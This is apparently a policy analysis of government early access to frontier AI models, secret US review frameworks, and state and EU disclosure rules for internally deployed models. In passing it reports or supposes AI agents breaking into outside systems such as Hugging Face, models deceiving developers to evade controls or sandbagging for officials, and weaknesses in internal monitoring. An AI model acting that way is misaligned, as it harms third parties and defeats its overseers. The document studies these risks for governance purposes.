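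This access proved easy to interrupt. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's early access therefore depends on the consent of the companies and, in practice, of the US government.

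### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave national security agencies a larger role in testing. The table summarises the main clauses of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| 2(a)–(c) | Agencies give priority to defending military, national security and civilian government networks. They also help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". |
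| 2(d) | The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. |
| 3(a) | Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". |
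| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government choose those partners together. |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. |
| 4 | The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. |
| 5(b) | The work depends on available funds. |

An earlier draft had a review period of 90 days. Under clause 3(b)(ii), the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be much earlier than the public release, although press reports often describe them as the last month before that release. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview 63 days before the public had Fable 5. If the government had gotten access 30 days before those partners, it would have been 93 days ahead of the public.

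The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was much better than its predecessors at AI research but no better at hacking would not qualify. Yet an advantage in research, like that of Anthropic's Model 2, is the kind most likely to widen a lead.

Under clause 3(c), developers still decide when to release a model, and the law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto. Trump may have had little choice, because according to the legal site Just Security, compulsory licensing would need either an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

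### A framework that stayed secret

The order required agencies to design the voluntary framework within 60 days, and they finished on time. On 4 August White House staff presented it to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

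Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review.

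It is largely unknown which companies are taking part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies. Companies that missed the briefings may stay out because they know too little about the terms, according to *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026). The secrecy therefore favours large developers, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

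The NSA's larger role may also leave the public with less information. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that CAISI was expected to keep testing models after the order but might not be able to publish its findings, and that some officials thought the new group would duplicate CAISI's work. Classified results can help officials prepare, but a hospital without access to them may not learn what attackers can now do.

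*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a September lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework's secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered. It is unclear whether the White House has published or changed it since. On 9 October, a new presidential task force moved away from purely voluntary arrangements by announcing that developers must report security incidents.

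### Models with no planned release

The order is ambiguous about models like Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Under clause 3(b)(i), a developer can ask about any model under development, even one it doesn't plan to release. But the 30-day access period in clause 3(b)(ii) is counted back from a planned release, so it never begins for a model without one.

Officials seem to have chosen the narrower reading. Axios reports that at the August briefing they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early-stage ones. This makes sense for testing, because results for an unfinished model soon go out of date. But the government then sees a model when its developer is about to give up exclusive use of it, and may never see one that stays inside the company.

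Axios also reports that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review, but doesn't specify whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. If they are the developer's, this would be the only part of the framework that restricts internal deployment, though only for 30 days.

In the earlier illustration, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A government that gets the model 30 days before release would then have its defence ready in time only if the developer releases the model within 57 days of first being able to use it. With a six-week internal period, the government gets the model on day 12 of the developer's use and has its defence ready on day 15. With a six-month internal period like GPT-4's, it gets the model on about day 150, four months after an attack could have been ready.

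Because the scheme is voluntary, a company could still show officials a model it never intends to sell. CAISI's tests of unreleased models and Anthropic's earlier cooperation with government researchers are precedents. But a company that wanted to abuse an internal model would be the least likely to volunteer it.

### What officials could do in 30 days

The House Republican Policy Committee says the order is meant to give the government an "early look" at powerful models and make it more aware of security risks. Awareness alone has some value. Officials who learn that a new model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller can tell operators to disconnect those controllers without waiting for a patch, and can decide which networks to inspect first.

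The government's 30 days are too short for repairs, because in the earlier calculation for a single flaw the patch was ready only after 58 days. If trusted partners then get 63 days, the head start totals 93 days, and 45 per cent of systems are still vulnerable when the public gets the model, compared with 89 per cent if only the partners have a head start. But the government's month makes this difference only if officials use it to search for flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. If they only measure the model's ability, repairs start no sooner than they would have without early access for the government.

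The clearinghouse in clause 2(d) could turn early knowledge into repairs. The Treasury leads it, but is relatively new to work on AI, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Congressional Research Service says that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, and that it is unclear who will do technical work such as the benchmark, and with what resources. The order tells the government to hire more security specialists, but people hired through that programme are very unlikely to have been ready for the first reviews.

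The government also has resources that companies lack. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. An analyst who knows which networks a foreign intelligence service has entered can test a model against the methods that service is likely to use. But officials cannot easily replace the companies' computing power. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the newsletter Natural20, the White House this spring opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations Mythos Preview, partly because it doubted that the company could serve them without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic denied that computing power was the limit, and in June it invited about 150 organisations.

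If officials depend on a developer's computers, their access is a weak check on that developer. The developer could slow or withdraw the service during a dispute. A model that was working against its operators could also give officials worse results than it gave the developer. A government would need its own copy of the model, and enough chips to run it, before it could count on using the model against the developer.

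### The government as a hidden holder

Giving the government its own copy creates the opposite danger, that the state could secretly hold the strongest AI. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials may therefore both test frontier models and use them in their own operations.

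The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and these jobs conflict when it finds a software flaw. With EternalBlue, it kept the flaw for breaking into networks instead of getting it fixed. With a model that finds thousands of flaws, the agency would face that choice thousands of times. Access under the order is subject to "use" requirements, which could forbid the agency from keeping such flaws for itself, but outsiders cannot read those requirements while the framework is secret.

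Secret control over who else gets a model also invites favouritism. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House denied giving approvals. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical case in which the president secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. No published rule would prevent this, though there is no evidence that it has happened.

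Government access is still safer in one respect than sole control by a company, because the government and the company can restrain each other. The Trump administration and Anthropic have been fighting in court since the spring, and neither is likely to cover up the other's abuses. The greater danger is that a government and a company cooperate, or that a president forces a company to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to share powerful capabilities among independent parties would help in both cases. AISI could be one of those parties, since it answers to a different government. The September request therefore mattered to Americans too, because it would have delayed testing by the one experienced government institute that the White House does not control.

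The Congressional Research Service warns that storing the details of many companies' models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for thieves. A single break-in might expose several companies' secrets, rather than the one company's secrets a thief would get from a laboratory.

### Countries without access

Most governments have neither a leading laboratory nor a testing agreement. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner under the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

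These countries can lose access even to models that are already on sale. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department banned foreigners from using it, which led Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. The best model publicly available to foreign banks and power companies was then less capable than the one they had just lost. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the government would regulate AI.

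The British research institute Chatham House argues in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that such models can help defenders all over the world, and that regulators and officials need information about what the models can do. Warning a foreign government about a model's abilities would carry less risk of theft or misuse than sharing the model. But the government would have to trust the American assessment, and it could not use the model to search its own software for flaws.

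A country could instead prepare with an open model, such as the Chinese GLM-5.3, which no foreign government could withdraw. The country would still be months behind the American laboratories. The US framework does not cover open models, so it offers no early warning about them.

### A licence in practice, or too little power

Critics who consider the voluntary scheme a licensing system mainly cite the June ban. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model generally on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch. The Center for American Progress calls this "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and argues that OpenAI had good reason to comply after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center accepts that a government may sometimes have to stop a dangerous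 model, but it wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials acted after the release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold, apparently because Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has a different complaint, that restricting access to the best American models endangers the country's lead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

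Other critics want the government to have more power. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the benchmark as the foundation that a compulsory system would need, but regrets that the same section of the order rules out such a system. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that the reviews could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short.

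Both groups have a point, because they are describing different powers. The order does not let officials demand a test, but export controls let them stop a release. The developer can still use a model whose release is stopped. OpenAI's staff could keep using GPT-5.6 during the 13 days between its limited launch and its general release, while most defenders could not. Such a delay is worthwhile if the partners repair enough software in the meantime. But if a government can block releases and cannot inspect internal models, a company has a reason to keep its best model internal to avoid scrutiny.

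## Disclosure laws for unreleased models

A company that uses its best model internally without releasing it avoids a release review, but rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union can still apply to that model. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws require a company to report on its internal use of a dangerous model, but they do not let officials forbid that use.

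### Three state laws with a common core

The state laws share most of their wording. They cover "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only officials who need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

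New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act (New York State Assembly, 2026) requires the same summaries as California's law but gives the office that receives them more power. Any change of schedule needs the office's approval, and the office can share the summaries with other government bodies and require further reports by rule. California's law mentions only incident reports and employees' complaints as documents that officials may share.

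The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds yearly audits from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties, including reporting on internal use. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the findings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the state's emergency management agency as the body in charge. The Illinois penalties below come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, and the European ones from an August report by The Next Web.

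| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Assessment of risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same | Same | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months, or as the office agrees | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
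| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Emergency management agency, in confidence; redacted audit for the public | Every three months, or as the agency agrees | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a model on the market, which may include internal use | Safety framework and a detailed model report | European AI Office | When the duty begins, then after material changes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

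In all three states, a developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving access to outside testers does not count as deployment, but giving access to defenders who want to repair their own software apparently does. A company that shares a model early with defenders would therefore have to publish a report on it sooner than one that shares it with nobody.

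The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, in a way that fits a model that escapes control better than an owner who abuses one. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Read literally, this leaves out a chief executive who personally directs a model to hack a government, because a human is overseeing the attack.

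The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be a bigger weakness. Sam McCandlish says most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If McCandlish counted operations as the statutes do, neither those models nor an equally efficient unreleased model would legally be a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

### The EU's research exemption

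European law is less explicit about internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how the AI Act could still apply. A company "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use, so internal use within the EU can trigger the Act. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. But under one of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is put into service. Staff nearly always use a model through such a system, with tools and access to company data, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in internal use.

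The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes into service. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial AI development should not qualify, since its purpose is to produce better products.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life. Their detailed reports must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or test other models, but are due only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for purely internal models, officials would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, under which internal use would usually count as placing the model on the market and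 so require a full report. Until somebody settles the question, the same model could require either a full report or mainly the high-level description.

The European Commission may soon have to decide how far the Act's research exemption extends. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, according to Reuters. The companies' agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented case of harm by an unreleased model. Even then, a company would find it harder to describe a model as an experiment if it used the model every day to write code.

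### A model kept inside for six months

Suppose a large developer with staff in all three states starts using a new frontier model on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 August, 181 days later. The developer sends its quarterly summaries on 31 March and 30 June.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary on day 58 and another on day 149. SB 53 does not require the developer to name the model in either summary, give its test scores or mention that it is stronger than any model on sale. The developer could truthfully write that it assessed the risk from internal use and found it low. The public gets a report on 1 August. If the developer gives the model to a group of network defenders on 1 June, the public report is due that day instead.

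New York's office receives the same summaries on the same days. It could send them to a federal agency, or could already have made a rule requiring more detail. Illinois also receives both summaries, but its audits begin too late to check them while the model is internal. In the EU, the developer would have to submit a full report around 1 February if its European staff use the model and the Commission accepts the broad reading. It would have to submit one only on release under the narrow reading.

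A model that stays internal for a shorter time may never appear in a summary before its release. If a developer starts using a model at a random point in a 91-day reporting cycle and releases it six weeks later, the chance that no report falls due in between is 49 in 91, or 54 per cent. A summary filed before release may still come too late to help a defender. In the earlier illustration of a 30-day attack and a 3-day defence, the defender has to begin before day 27. A quarterly report arrives that early only 30 per cent of the time, and it goes to a state office that may not tell the defender.

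Incident reports are due sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But they are required only for a "critical safety incident", which must involve a death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the hypothetical model broke into another company as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt, the duty to report would probably depend on whether the model had deceived its developer. The EU code is broader because, according to Kwon and Casper, it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the company never releases the model.

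### Scope, change and verification

Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, identify three gaps in the rules on internal use, one of which is unclear scope. California and New York require a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. This ambiguity matters less because the duty to send summaries does not contain that word. However, the duty covers "any assessment" of internal risk, and the developer largely decides when to make one.

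The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could keep a model in-house for years without breaking the ban.

Internal models also change faster than the reporting schedule. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it every day and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to count as material under the company's own criteria. Engineers may also make several copies that develop separately. Unlike a released product, which changes in steps that customers can see, an internal model may go from experiment to daily use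 without any moment that officials could recognise as deployment.

The remaining gap is verification. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and competitors learn something about it. They don't get this information about an internal model, and officials cannot request documents about a system they have never heard of. Officials can use New York's register of developers to find out which companies to ask, but not what models those companies have. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site.

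Employees can supply some of the missing information. SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who only uses the model has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

Kwon and Casper suggest that the duties depend on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, rather than on whether the company calls it research. They also suggest that companies give officials the data behind each summary and that penalties rise with revenue. California's current maximum penalty, $1 million, is 0.2 per cent of the smallest revenue the law covers. Illinois's audits partly address the point about verification, but an auditor can confirm that a company sent its summaries on time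 without testing the model.

### What a useful report would contain

A law that requires only a summary lets companies decide what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information for companies to disclose. The proposal covers models that are also on sale if the company uses them for sensitive work such as training other models.

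| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how internal models differ from public ones; their share of the computing power | Outsiders can see sudden advances and estimate the danger | Rivals learn the research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without guidance; how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Competitors copy working methods; the company faces criticism |
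| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of tests for misalignment | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Outsiders can judge whether anyone restrains insiders | A company may justify weak rules by pointing to a rival's weaker ones |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a general account and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could also delay publication, or report the trend in its computing use without the amounts. They have evidence that outside scrutiny improves security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

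The short list for a company that will disclose only a little has four items: how its internal models differ from public ones, which safeguards it uses, which worrying behaviour it monitors and how it would respond, and how much of the work on its training process a human expert reviews. The comparison with public models is the most useful for judging a balance of power, because it gives outsiders some idea of how far ahead the unreleased models are. The list omits the number of people with access, although that number would help to show whether one executive could use the model alone.

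The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, published a more detailed proposal in April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) calls for each company to argue that its riskiest internal model is acceptably safe. The argument has to address means, motive and opportunity, both for a model that misbehaves and for an employee who misuses one. A model's means are its abilities, its motive is any tendency to act against its developer, and its opportunity is what its permissions and the monitoring would let it do.

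A model needs a report if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a new model seriously undermines the previous safety argument, the developer must send the regulator a full update within 14 days. Quarterly reports are still required, to cover small changes that add up. For the hypothetical model of February 2027, a regulator would have a detailed report by day 14 instead of a possibly uninformative summary on day 58.

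Delaney and colleagues would put information about employees' access and safeguards against insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide. They also want companies to present the strongest objections to their own conclusions and explain any omissions, which would make a vague report easier to recognise. But the company would still decide whether a new model had undermined its safety argument, so the proposal does more to shorten the delay than to solve the problem of verification.

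### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August report shows what a willing company will disclose. It revealed the existence of the stronger Model 2 and, as Axios reported, that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also admitted that for about eleven months it had run its contractors' chats without the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons. The Next Web considered this the more serious admission in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

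SB 53 did not require any of this to be public. thezvi wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming, and thought moderately better of the company for it, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers cannot easily check that assumption. Anthropic said in an earlier risk report that it removes text that could help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Some outsiders can read the removed text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses the February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and a separate document with results from Anthropic's internal monitoring.

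In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but examples withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Delaney and colleagues would call this an argument from means, the kind they expect to weaken soonest as models improve.

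Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would therefore have reached roughly the right conclusion about July's models, but with too much confidence in the monitoring. This is a reason to pair public reports with review by outsiders who can see what the reports omit. Such review is becoming more common. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their strongest internal models for a study of the risks inside each company, the first to cover several developers at once.

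### The case for disclosure and the case against

Disclosure gives software companies time to prepare, and a regulator who knows about a model can ask to test it. A rival laboratory can strengthen its security or, if it has a similar model, propose a joint limit. Published reports also leave a record, and SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework, so a promise in that framework to report on internal models becomes enforceable. The company can withdraw the promise, but it has to publish the change and justify it.

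Formal models give some support to the objection that disclosure could encourage racing, since rivals who learn that they are nearly level may drop their precautions. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company might speed up its own automated research after seeing a competitor move computing power to internal use. The one recent test is weak evidence against the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on unreleased models this autumn, and in the same weeks Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run.

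Disclosure helps thieves less than it might seem. Foreign intelligence services already assume that the leading laboratories have unreleased models, and Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one. Details of the safeguards would help a thief much more than knowing that a model exists. Similarly, saying in general terms that an internal model is well ahead at programming reveals little about trade secrets, whereas disclosing the training method could save a competitor months.

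Vague reports are a harder problem, because the laws punish false statements but not vague ones. Anthropic's long and candid report produced headlines about a secret model and missing bioweapon filters. A company that sent California a single reassuring page would have produced none. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's related concern that companies required to publish their findings may look less hard for problems. Specific questions would help, because a company can't easily be vague when it has to state how many people can use its best model. New York's office can already ask such questions by rule.

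Some critics consider even honest reporting too weak a remedy. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". A company that discloses a serious risk to the state can keep using the model and still comply fully with SB 53.

### Knowing about a model without having it

A hospital that learns of a stronger unreleased model can't use it, but it can start on precautions that don't require it, provided the warning comes early enough. Suppose the precautions take 20 days and an attack comes 30 days after internal use begins. If the developer gave public notice on the first day of internal use, the hospital would be ready on day 20. With notice on day 14, the deadline in the IAPS proposal, it would not be ready until day 34, after the attack. A developer usually knows before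 training ends that a stronger model is coming, so a duty to give notice before internal use begins would help defenders more than a fuller report afterwards. The earlier notice would be less precise, because nobody can fully test an unfinished model.

Disclosure most benefits those who already have some other power over the company. A national government can demand access, restrict exports or pass a law. A court can order the company to produce documents, and large customers can take their business elsewhere. Disclosure can restore part of the balance for them, since they lacked only a reason to act. Ordinary citizens and small countries have much less power over the company, and they depend on a government that knows about the model and is willing to act for them.

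The state laws do not reliably get this information to legislators or hospitals. California's summaries go to an emergency office that has no authority to restrict a model, and the statute does not provide for passing them to the federal government. New York's office may pass its summaries on but does not have to. A legislator in either state, or a hospital in any state, may therefore learn about the next model like Model 2 only if its developer chooses to announce it or an employee talks to a journalist.
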